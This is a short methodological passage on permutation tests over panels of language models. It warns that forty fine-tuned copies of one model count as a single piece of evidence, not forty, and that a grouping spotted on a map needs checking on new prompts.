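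If a panel includes 40 fine-tuned copies of one model, shuffling their labels separately treats them as 40 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers should keep only one copy or shuffle the whole set as a single unit. If they found the grouping by looking at a map, they should test it on new prompts and answers.
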